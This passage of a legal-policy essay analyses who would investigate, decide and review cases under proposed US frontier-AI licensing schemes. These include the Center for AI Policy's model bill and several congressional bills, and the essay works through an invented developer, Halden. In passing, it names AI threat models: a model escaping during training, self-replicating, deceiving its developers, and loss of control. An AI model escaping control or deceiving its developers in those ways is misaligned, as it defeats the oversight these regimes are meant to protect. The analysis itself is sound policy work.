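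After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a President can very probably create such a vacancy at will through dismissals. Nominating no one has the same effect. A White House that opposed AI licensing could therefore block a split-enforcement system without changing the law or acting against the prosecuting agency.

### Securities: do in-house judges favour their agency?

SEC staff investigate possible violations and ask the commissioners for permission to bring a case. For years they could often choose between a federal court and one of the SEC's own administrative law judges. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 widened that choice by letting the agency seek penalties from almost anyone before its own judges. Appeals from those judges went to the commissioners, who had approved the charges. Since *Jarkesy*, the SEC has had to go to court when it seeks civil penalties for fraud. The best-known figures on bias in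 agency hearings come from the period before that ruling.

*SEC Wins With In-House Judges*, a May 2015 *Wall Street Journal* analysis by Jean Eaglesham, compared the outcomes of contested SEC cases from October 2010 through March 2015. The SEC won against 90% of defendants before its own judges and 69% in federal court. When defendants appealed to the commissioners, the commissioners sided with the agency about 95% of the time. A former SEC judge, Lillian McEwen, told the newspaper that the chief judge had criticised her for ruling too often for defendants.

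The comparison attracted wide attention, and defendants cited it in challenges to the SEC's hearings. But the SEC chose where to bring its cases, and the two groups contained different kinds of cases. Some cases need little more than proof that a company failed to file its reports. Others require proof of what an executive knew two years earlier, and the SEC loses these more often wherever it brings them.

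Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the SEC wins 95% of simple cases and 65% of difficult ones, whether its own judges or federal courts hear them. If 80% of the cases before its own judges are simple, it will win 89% there. If only 15% of its court cases are simple, it will win about 70% in court. The gap is almost the same as the one the *Journal* found, although neither set of judges in this example favours either side.

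Law professor Urska Velikonja examined the accusation in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (*Washington Law Review*, 2017) by comparing how SEC enforcement actions from before and after Dodd-Frank ended in each forum. She found no robust correlation between forum and outcome. On her evidence, the raw gap in win rates does not show that the judges were biased.

The figures do not show that the SEC's judges were impartial, either. If the SEC took weaker cases to its own judges because it expected an easier hearing, bias and weak evidence could cancel each other out in the figures. Most defendants also settle, and they may accept harsher terms if they expect to lose before an agency judge. A study of contested decisions misses that effect. An experiment that randomly assigned similar cases to the two forums would give a much better answer, but the SEC never ran one.

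The SEC's separation of staff also failed in practice. In April 2022 the agency disclosed that enforcement personnel had been able to open memos written by the staff who advise the commissioners on in-house cases. The two groups formally worked apart, but their databases were badly configured. The SEC said it had found no evidence that this changed any result, but it nevertheless dismissed 42 pending cases in June 2023. An AI agency that housed both groups would need to separate their document systems as well as their job descriptions, particularly if staff used the same AI tools to search the agency's files.

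### Speed, bias, expertise and paralysis

The aviation procedure involves two agencies but is the fastest of the four because the statute sets deadlines. The NRC keeps everything in one agency but tells its presiding officers only to act expeditiously. At the workplace-safety commission, the judges' target for complex cases is 20 months, and they met it in 91% of such cases in fiscal 2025. A separate tribunal for AI could therefore act quickly in an emergency if Congress set a deadline and paid for enough judges to meet it. But five days would be very little time to examine a large training run, and a judge might have to rely on the agency's account of the danger.

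The evidence on bias is thinner than the public argument suggests. Velikonja's results make it hard to conclude from win rates alone that in-house judges are biased, while the 42 dismissed cases show that a separation rule can be broken unintentionally. Under split enforcement, a President can still appoint the prosecutor's former lawyer to decide the cases. Rules on when members must step aside therefore matter in both designs, and a small tribunal needs substitutes for those who do.

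The NRC can secure technical knowledge most easily, because scientists and engineers can sit as its judges. Under *Martin*, a separate tribunal can manage with less knowledge of what the rules were meant to do, because it defers to the agency that wrote them, but it still has to decide what happened. In Halden's case, it might have to judge whether a partial test measured the same dangerous ability as the full test, and a panel of lawyers would depend on experts from the two sides.

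When a tribunal stops working, who benefits depends on the rule that applies in the meantime. In workplace-safety cases, an employer that contests a citation can put off paying the penalty and fixing the hazard, so an empty commission favours employers. An emergency order, however, remains in force during the appeal, so an empty tribunal would favour the agency. If an AI law let Halden keep training while it appealed, a vacancy could allow the company to finish the disputed run. If the law made Halden stop during the appeal, it could remain closed without a final decision.

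A statute can limit both dangers. It could make a judge's decision final, and open to appeal in court, if the members above that judge fail to rule within a fixed time. It could also bar a lone member from sending cases to a commission that cannot decide them. If an AI law protects its judges from dismissal, it should also state that the rest of the system survives if a court removes that protection. *Top Five Labor Law Developments For July 2026*, by Jackson Lewis lawyer Pierson-Scheinberg (2026), describes how two Texas federal courts dealt differently with unconstitutional job protections for labor board officials. One struck out the protections and let the board's case continue, while the other stopped the board's proceedings.

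## The Center for AI Policy's model bill: permits decided by panels inside the agency

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has drafted a complete licensing statute for frontier AI, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The bill would create an agency that, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could both investigate companies and decide whether they may operate. The group first posted the draft in March 2024 on a web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which connects it to an action plan by the company Gladstone AI. In the group's formal announcement on April 9, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the danger on their own.

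The group wrote the bill for members of Congress to adopt or adapt, and none had sponsored it when critics first attacked it in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through it section by section in *RTFB*. He agrees with most of the bill's core ideas but objects to several parts of its process for deciding permits.

### Four permits for one model

The bill sorts AI systems into tiers. A system starts in the lowest tier, which imposes no duties, if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure computation. Above that amount, a developer must register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks, it counts as "high-concern" and the developer must therefore stop training. The high-concern tier also includes any system at or very near the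 frontier of AI development, so it would include the model that Halden, the invented developer, is training.

A high-concern system needs four separate permits. They cover the three stages at which Smith thought a government could require a licence, and add possession of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz lists what each permit covers and what the agency would consider:

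| Permit | What it covers | Main points the agency scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of computing hardware | Checks on customers' identity, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | Predicted abilities, computation budget, plans to halt if the predictions fail, protection against the model's escape |
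| Model weights | One set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final model, offered to a specific set of users | Evidence that the model is safe, plans for monitoring and shutdown, risk of weapons, hacking or self-replication |

A developer must apply again if it substantially changes the hardware, the model or the group of users. Splitting the permits lets the agency refuse deployment without ending the research, or approve a data centre without approving everything a company might train there. It can also cause delays, because the agency has 60 days to decide each application. If Halden applied for each of the four permits only after receiving the previous one, it could wait 240 days in total, even if the agency met every deadline.

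The bill treats specialised systems more leniently, but accounts differ on how much. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, wrote that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. Mowshowitz described a fast-track form of less than two pages for weather forecasting, self-driving cars, fraud detection and similar uses.

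### From the score sheet to the courts

Suppose Halden applies for its training permit. The agency's head, the Administrator, whom the President appoints subject to Senate confirmation, has already issued rules for scoring applications. The bill lists the factors to consider, but these rules set the passing score, and the agency must revisit them every year. Besides the points in the table, the agency considers Halden's insurance, its system for reporting incidents, its record of forecasting what its models can do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans.

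Three human judges ("AI Judges" in the bill), drawn at random from a pool that the Administrator appoints, then score the application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges can grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The conditions may include outside audits and a cap on computation. The bill anticipates that the agency may lack the staff to decide within 60 days.

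The random draw keeps the Administrator from picking three friendly judges for a favoured company or three hostile ones for a rival. It doesn't prevent the whole pool from leaning one way, because the Administrator appoints every judge in it. It also makes decisions depend partly on luck. Suppose four of the ten judges in the pool would approve Halden's application. If a majority decides, a random panel of three has a one-in-three chance of approving it. If Halden could reapply twice and draw a new panel each time, its chance of at least one approval would rise to about 70%. Mowshowitz notes that a random system has no easy answer to resubmissions. One remedy could be to send a revised application back to the judges who refused the first one.

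If the panel refuses, Halden can appeal to a board with fixed membership, which may choose to decide the matter afresh, and then to a court. Mowshowitz describes no review of the board's decision by the Administrator, and that could cause a constitutional problem. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make final decisions that no Senate-confirmed official could review. The Court fixed this by letting the patent agency's head overrule the judges. A court might fix the AI bill the same way, by letting the Administrator overrule the board, but then the random panels would protect applicants much less.

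The separation rule in the Administrative Procedure Act would not help Halden at this stage, because the rule does not apply to initial licences, and every new model requires several of them under this bill. The bill itself would have to separate investigators from the panel.

A commenter on the copy of Mowshowitz's essay *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* posted to the forum LessWrong doubts that judges should have the last word. The commenter suggests deciding applications on technical grounds and using judges only to ensure that the process is fair, or using a committee made up mostly of technical experts, with a non-voting lawyer. The nuclear agency's boards mix legal and technical members, which seems a better model, since an application may depend on both what a capability test measured and what the rules required.

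Much of the agency's power lies in the rules the panels apply. Another comment on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* calls the rulemaking section a one-way ratchet, because the agency can freely make permits harder to get but must make specific findings before making them easier to get. If a company challenges a stricter definition or scoring rule, a court may set it aside only if clear and convincing evidence shows that doing so would pose no major security risk, or if the Administrator exceeded the powers in the Act. The Administrator can also put an urgent rule into effect without the usual waiting period for Congress to consider it. If the Administrator raised the pass mark a week before Halden applied, Halden would have trouble getting a court to lower it again.

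### Who can stop a run or take a permit away

Halden now has its training permit, and an engineer reports that the company skipped a required test. According to Reason, the Administrator could subpoena witnesses, demand evidence and conduct raids, even in a "proactive" investigation with no specific suspicion. The agency could also halt work on a model that turned out more capable than its permit allowed. Mowshowitz describes in detail how a company gets a permit, but describes no ordinary procedure for revoking one when a company breaches its terms. If the statute left that open, the notice rule in section 558(c) would still apply, but it would not settle whether the Administrator, the original panel or a new panel should decide.

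The bill is much clearer about emergency powers. The President can declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. During that time the government may suspend permits, halt frontier AI work, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware, or impose a general moratorium. A final clause allows any other action consistent with the Act that the Administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk, so the Administrator would apparently choose many of the measures. *Reason* adds that the Administrator could have hardware and software destroyed, send guards to clear buildings, and call on the FBI and the US Marshals.

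The Administrator also has some emergency powers before the President acts, and the bill's critics and sponsors disagree about how long they last. Reason says they last six months and are enough to close the whole frontier AI industry. Green-Lowe answers that they lapse after two months unless the President approves them. Both could be right if six months is the maximum and the powers need the President's approval to last beyond two, but neither explains it that way. The difference hardly matters for Halden, because its run has five weeks left, less than either period.

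Mowshowitz defends the President's power by asking what else a President should do if a system poses an imminent danger, since Congress could not pass a law in time. That is a good argument for letting someone stop a run immediately, but a weaker one for a year without a hearing. The bill could require its appeals board to quickly review whether the emergency is real, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for grounded pilots, with a somewhat longer deadline because the technical question is harder.

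Civil and criminal cases would go to court. Private parties and the government could sue a developer over harm from its system, often without having to prove carelessness. Defying an emergency order would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, so the agency would seldom need an injunction. The same penalty would apply to anyone who knowingly lied in an application, trained a model after a refusal, or knowingly broke a permit's conditions. The Justice Department, which normally prosecutes federal crimes, would have to prove to a jury that Halden's managers knew the test was compulsory. Halden's claim that the wording made the test optional would be a serious defence.

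Mowshowitz pointed out that these penalties give a developer that expects to be refused a permit an incentive to go ahead without applying. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit is a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, while applying, being refused and training anyway is a felony.

### Ties to industry and money from fines

The bill has strict rules on conflicts of interest for the agency's senior staff. They may not own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. For three years after leaving they may not lobby, and they may accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worries about officials moving between the agency and industry, but also that these limits are too harsh.

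The conflict rules would certainly shrink the pool of experts. An agency hiring senior staff in December 2026 could not hire anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory since December 2023, which would exclude nearly everyone with direct experience of training recent models there. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base pay in many posts. Even so, the panels might depend heavily on their private technical evaluators. If the conflict rules cover only senior employees, an evaluator could advise on Halden's application while hoping for a job at a competitor. The reasoning in *Gibson v. Berryhill*, in which the members of a licensing board stood to gain customers, suggests extending the rules at least to the judges and anyone who advises them on a particular case.

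The agency as a whole may also have a financial interest. Reason objects that the agency would be funded by the fines and fees it collects, which would encourage it to impose more of them and weaken Congress's control over its budget. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), where an Ohio mayor judged traffic cases whose fines supplied a major part of his village's income. The Court held that this denied defendants an impartial judge. Application fees are less troubling because the agency receives them whether it approves or refuses. Congress could solve the problem with fines by sending them to the Treasury.

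The bill would also let prosecutors charge agency employees who "willfully and intentionally" refuse to perform their duties under the Act, according to Reason. That might discourage officials from ignoring a dangerous model, but it might also discourage them from refusing to carry out an emergency order they believed was unlawful.

### Which mistake an appeal should correct

Mowshowitz thinks the appeals protect against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In AI licensing, Mowshowitz argues, the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model, yet a refused company can go to the appeals board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz would prefer a less demanding standard and fewer attempts to meet it.

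Suppose the panel and the appeals board each get 10% of cases wrong, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that everyone who may appeal does.

| Who decides | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| The panel alone | 10% | 10% |
| The panel, then the board if the applicant loses | 19% | 1% |
| The panel, then the board whichever side loses | 10% | 10% |
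| The panel and the board must both approve | 1% | 19% |

One-way appeals nearly double the share of dangerous models that get through. In practice the increase would be smaller, because the board would see much of the same evidence as the panel and tend to make the same mistakes. But more dangerous models would still get through than without the appeals, which supports Mowshowitz.

The best answer to the objection is that an agency can raise the standard to allow for the extra attempt. Suppose stricter rules led each body to approve only 5% of dangerous models, but also to refuse 20% of safe ones. With one-way appeals, just under 10% of dangerous models would get through and only 4% of safe ones would fail. That is about as safe as a single panel under the original rules, and fairer to applicants. The appeal causes trouble mainly if the people who set the standard forget to account for it.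 Without an appeal, a company that a panel refused out of dislike would also have no remedy inside the agency.

The bill has a counterweight, a deputy administrator for the public interest. Jules Robins, who read the bill after Mowshowitz asked for volunteers, welcomed giving a second official, apparently this deputy, legal standing to contest an agency head who is not cautious enough. If the deputy could take approvals to the appeals board on behalf of the people whom a dangerous model might hurt, the system would move from the second row of the table to the third. Robins does not specify whether the deputy could challenge a panel's approval or only the Administrator's own choices, but complains that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy.

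Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could very probably also dismiss the deputy at will, including for objecting to a model the President wanted released. A lawsuit by the deputy against the Administrator would have a second problem, because federal courts hear only real disputes between opposing parties and both officials answer to the same President. An appeal to the agency's own board would avoid the second problem. A stronger version would let an outside group or a state bring the challenge, though the challenger would have to show a court that the approval harmed it.

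Robins also liked that disagreement inside the agency favours refusal. If that means one dissenting judge can block a permit, then with four willing judges in a pool of ten, Halden's chance of approval from a random panel would fall from one in three to one in thirty.

### Scoring a company's reputation

The word "reputation" in the scoring factors alarmed Mowshowitz more than most of the bill. It means that following the rules is not enough to earn a permit. Officials could refuse Elon Musk a permit because they disliked him, or shut out newcomers who have had no time to build a reputation. This wide discretion also weakens a refused applicant's due-process claim under *Roth*, since a company can hardly argue that it is entitled to be well regarded.

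Mowshowitz also gives the best reply, which is that developers can get around a fixed checklist, and an agency that must ignore obvious bad faith will need harsher rules for everyone. There is also a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the nuclear agency ask about an applicant's character. A company that had twice hidden test results from regulators would be a worse risk than one with a clean record, even if their written plans were identical.

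That reply justifies looking at a company's conduct, which is narrower than its reputation. The bill could require panels to score documented violations, the accuracy of the company's forecasts, and its past honesty with regulators. A company with no record could get a neutral score. If panels also had to give written reasons, a court could check those reasons against the evidence, which it cannot easily do with a general impression.

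The bill's scoring could exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download, without an explicit rule against them. The bill requires the agency to weigh the benefits and risks of these models and forbids automatic decisions about them. But Mowshowitz calculates that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment considerations, since its developer cannot trace users, prevent modifications or shut it down. Green-Lowe points out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them. Neither protection would help much if no open model could reach the pass mark.

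### Is a permit a form of censorship?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it occurs, and US courts treat such bans with great suspicion. Mowshowitz replied mostly that libertarian groups make this objection to nearly every bill, which does not answer the legal point.

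The First Amendment analysis differs among the four permits. A permit for a cluster of chips regulates industrial equipment. A training permit is harder to classify, because the First Amendment may protect the algorithms that programmers write. It probably does not protect the resulting weights, because nobody writes them or reads them as a message. The deployment permit is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because people use language models to write and to get information, and the agency would score a model partly on what it might tell them.

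The Constitution allows some permit systems even for protected expression. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in city parks. The rule did not depend on what speakers planned to say, it gave officials adequate standards, and a refused applicant could go to court. The AI bill offers court review, and its defenders could argue that it targets dangerous abilities rather than opinions. Its standards are its weak point. A panel can refuse a permit over "reputation", under a pass mark that the Administrator sets later, which gives it considerable freedom to punish a company for its views. If a court treated the permits as censorship of content, it would also apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). That case required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected, whereas the bill requires the developer to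 sue.

The charge of prior restraint therefore looks too broad as an objection to the whole bill but more serious as an objection to the deployment permit. Under an unusual clause on partial invalidity, if a court found one part unconstitutional, the rest would remain in force unless keeping it made major security risks worse, and the court should amend the faulty part instead of striking it out. Mowshowitz thinks this is good law. Courts sometimes read a statute narrowly to save it, but they are reluctant to write new provisions, so Congress would do better to draft its own fallback for the deployment permit.

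The Cato Institute continues to criticize vague standards. In July 2026 it complained that nobody knew what had made recent models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough, under a federal evaluation process that a White House executive order had set up (Cato Institute 2026).

### The 2025 version puts private auditors first

The group published a revised bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29 of that year. It exempts narrow systems with limited uses and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. According to the group's announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025), independent auditors now evaluate a frontier system first and certify that its safeguards are enough to prevent a catastrophe. A federal office, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audit and may require more safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. The announcement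 mentions minimum security standards for AI data centres but no separate permits for hardware, training or weights, and no random panels.

This change partly meets Mowshowitz's objection about appeals. A system now needs approval from both an auditor and the agency, as in the last row of the table, where few dangerous models get through and more safe ones fail. The benefit depends on the auditors' independence. A developer that can choose and pay its own auditor may look for a lenient one. The agency could also come to rely on certificates it lacks the staff to check, and its approval would then add little to the auditor's.

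If only deployment needs a permit, the review also comes later. A model can do harm before its release if someone steals its weights or if it escapes during training, and under the 2024 bill the review covered both dangers before a run began. Under the new version, the agency might first learn of Halden's skipped test from an audit report, after the five weeks were over.

The 2025 bill keeps emergency powers but adds compensation for innocent parties. If the government closed a data centre over Halden's conduct, another company renting chips there could presumably claim for its losses. Officials might find it easier to act early if they knew bystanders would be compensated, but the prospect of a very large payout could also make them hesitate.

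The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the new bill "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" for protecting humanity. The group still invited congressional offices to take any part they liked. A sponsor who copied the emergency powers but left out the compensation would give officials the same authority to close a data centre, with no duty to pay the bystanders.

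## Licensing bills in Congress and plans for compute permits

Since 2023, members of Congress have made four proposals to let the federal government license, test or forbid frontier models, but none has become law. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote a one-page framework in September 2023 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

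| | 2023 framework | 2024 bill | 2025 bill | 2026 ban (sponsors' summary and press accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | An independent oversight body | Nobody, but a Commerce official can forbid release | Nobody, but the developer must take part in Energy Department tests | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Who investigates | The same body, through audits | The same Commerce official | The Energy Department | The new department |
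| Who sues or prosecutes | The same body, perhaps with state attorneys general | The Attorney General | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who withdraws permission | Not specified | No express power to withdraw | There is no permission to withdraw | Not specified |
| Who reviews the decision | Not specified | The Secretary of Commerce | Not specified | Not specified |
| Conflict rules | "Strong" rules, without details | None of its own | None of its own | None described |

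### The 2023 framework: an independent body in outline

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that companies should register with an independent oversight body and hold a licence from it if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants and bring enforcement cases. The senators also suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the body, and they wanted injured people to be able to sue.

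The framework does not specify who would decide a contested case. If auditors found that Halden had skipped a test, the body might revoke the licence itself, as the nuclear regulator can, or it might have to persuade a separate tribunal to do so.

The word "independent" also means much less than it did in 2023, when Congress could still protect the members of a commission from dismissal. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress very probably cannot. The senators' suggestion about state attorneys general therefore matters more now, because a President cannot dismiss them, and they could keep suing if a White House told the federal body to stop. But most are elected, and some would have a large AI company among their state's employers or would be campaigning against one.

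The framework requires conflict-of-interest rules strong enough to stop companies from capturing the body and to limit how staff move between the body and the companies. It does not specify how long an official must have been out of the industry, or whether the rules cover outside advisers. The Center for AI Policy tried to fill in those details with its three-year limits.

### The 2024 bill: a veto before release

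Romney's bill would set up an office in the Commerce Department under a new Under Secretary for AI Safety, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for dangerous fields such as biology. The office could test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it would have no grounds to object to a model that deceived its developers but gave no help with weapons or hacking.

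The Under Secretary designs a test, which must measure how much more danger a person could pose with the model than without it. The developer runs the test on its own model and submits the results with notice that it wants to release the model. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must end within 90 days, and compares the results with a standard rubric. If the risks to national security remain "insufficiently mitigated", the Under Secretary may forbid release but must explain why.

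The bill gives the Under Secretary a veto rather than a licensing power, since a developer needs no approval if the Under Secretary does nothing. It also does not clearly require the developer to wait for a decision. It requires a test and a notice, and it bans the release of any model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. A company could release a model the day after giving notice without clearly breaking either rule. The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap by using the bill's power to set timelines by regulation.

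The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after reviewing it for someone "seeking to deploy" it, so the veto ends once the model is released. The bill contains no express power to recall a model that later proves dangerous. The Attorney General may ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", but only to enforce the Act, which a developer that passed its review might not have violated.

Halden's skipped test would be a violation, because the bill's standards for adversarial testing apply during training. The Under Secretary could fine Halden up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a judge to order compliance, but nobody at Commerce could stop the run. The office might never learn that Halden skipped the test, since it relies on what developers report. It can demand more material during a review, but the bill gives it no express power to issue subpoenas or enter a data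 centre. Owners of very large data centres would have to report the centres' locations but would not need a permit.

A developer that loses can ask the Under Secretary for a second review and the Secretary of Commerce to overrule the result, each within 90 days. If it used both, it could wait 280 days, including the five days the office has to announce each review's result. The Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior, and the bill does not stop the two from discussing the model before the Secretary decides. The separation rule in the Administrative Procedure Act would not stop them either, because the bill does not require a hearing on the record.

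The bill has no clause on court review, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets companies challenge most final agency decisions unless another statute rules that out. A court would probably apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. The fines are more vulnerable to legal challenge. The bill directs the Under Secretary to issue them but does not specify how a company may contest one. After the Supreme Court's ruling on the telecoms regulator's fines, the safest course would be for the Justice Department to sue for the money and let the company have a jury trial.

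The bill adds no conflict-of-interest rules either, so general federal law would apply. A criminal statute bars executive-branch employees from working on a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Ethics rules also restrict work on a former employer's affairs for a year after leaving, though an agency can waive that limit. An official who left Halden thirteen months ago could probably review its next model. The office could hire and dismiss up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules. This would help it recruit, but it would also make it easier to fire a reviewer who disagreed with the Under Secretary.

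Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

### The 2025 bill: a test that nobody can fail

Blumenthal and Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act requires less of the decision-maker. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, which runs national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum under Romney's bill. If Halden's violation lasted the five weeks left in its run, the fine would be at least $35 million.

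The bill requires a developer to take part in the tests in order to release a model, but it sets no pass mark, so the developer could still release a model that did badly. This removes much of the worry about investigators also acting as judges, because they would have little to decide. The Secretary would report to Congress and propose a permanent system of oversight, which would postpone the question of who should have the power to refuse a release.

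The Secretary could regain some of that power by demanding information. Suppose Halden hands over its weights and logs but withholds a customer's confidential data, and the Secretary insists on seeing it. Halden would then be out of compliance and unable to release its model. The bill names nobody to settle the dispute before the fines begin. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court objected to a Minnesota railway law whose penalties were so heavy that no company could risk challenging the rates in court. Halden could make the same objection to the bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day. Setting a short deadline for a judge to rule on disputed requests, with no fines in the meantime, would answer that objection.

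Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included an Energy Department programme of the same name in a wider proposal that also covers children's safety online. According to an outline from her office, the programme would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of incidents, including loss of control.

### The 2026 ban: charters from a new department

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Their definition of it changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, included any system that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires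 a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity. The earlier wording would have put far more of today's models at risk of a ban.

The bill also has two tiers below superintelligence. It bans systems with certain warning signs, which it calls precursor characteristics, and pauses work on other systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Stan (2026) wrote in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company such as Halden would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also need approval for each model before release, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

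The department would combine several of the roles in a contested case. It would write the safety rules, monitor systems throughout their life cycle and inspect them. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. A board of experts would give it scientific advice. The sponsors' summary describes no separate judge, no appeal, and no conflict rules for the department's staff or the board. The Justice Department would normally handle criminal cases.

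Someone has to declare the department ready before the pause can end, and that decision could be disputed. The Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a President could do so by nominating nobody. Vacancies at the workplace-safety commission have helped employers who contest a citation, but vacancies at the department would keep every advanced developer shut. A President who wanted to end the pause could appoint a secretary who issued brief rules and chartered everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

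The ban on precursors gives officials even more discretion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is an ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release credits current models with automating research, so the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. That is true of weaker chatbots, but Reason's reading fits the strongest models better. An official who decided that Halden's model "greatly" accelerated research would end Halden's business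 without finding any harm or broken promise.

The prison terms make this discretion more serious. Company decision-makers who break the law recklessly or on purpose could get up to 20 years in prison. A manager who suspected that a model could automate research and carried on without checking might be guilty. Under the Center for AI Policy's model bill, however, prosecutors would have to prove that the manager knowingly broke a permit's conditions.

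Casar now also favours a shorter bill. Reason reported that in November 2026 he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. Even the shorter bill would require somebody to decide when ordinary AI-assisted programming becomes self-improvement.

### Who would impose the "corporate death penalty"?

Under the sponsors' summary, companies that break or evade the ban face the "corporate death penalty", but the summary does not identify the official or court that would impose it. *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, on the government technology news site MeriTalk, explains the phrase as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide instead describes the penalty as loss of authorisation to operate, with possible forfeiture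 of assets and intellectual property connected to the violation.

A company that loses its authorisation can keep its staff and buildings and find other work. Dissolution ends the whole company, including any part not involved in the violation. Its creditors have to claim against its remaining assets, and its customers lose their supplier.

Banking law has two ways to revoke a federal charter. If a national bank's directors knowingly violate the banking laws, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, has to sue, and a federal court must find the violation before the bank loses its charter. If a criminal court has convicted a bank of money laundering, the Comptroller can hold a hearing and terminate the charter without a second lawsuit. In both cases a court establishes the wrongdoing first, so a statute that let the Secretary of Artificial Intelligence both find the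 violation and cancel the charter would give the regulator much more power than the Comptroller has.

Dissolving Halden might also conflict with the right to a jury. Taking away its permit protects the public from one activity, while dissolving the company looks more like punishment. Governments have also long challenged corporate charters through *quo warranto*, a procedure that began in the common-law courts. Neither point settles whether a jury is required, but together they give a company facing dissolution a better jury claim than one facing an ordinary revocation.

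Dissolving a company by mistake would be very hard to repair. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents about its client Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff. Congress could reduce this danger by delaying dissolution until all appeals are over and relying on an injunction to keep the company from training anything in the meantime.

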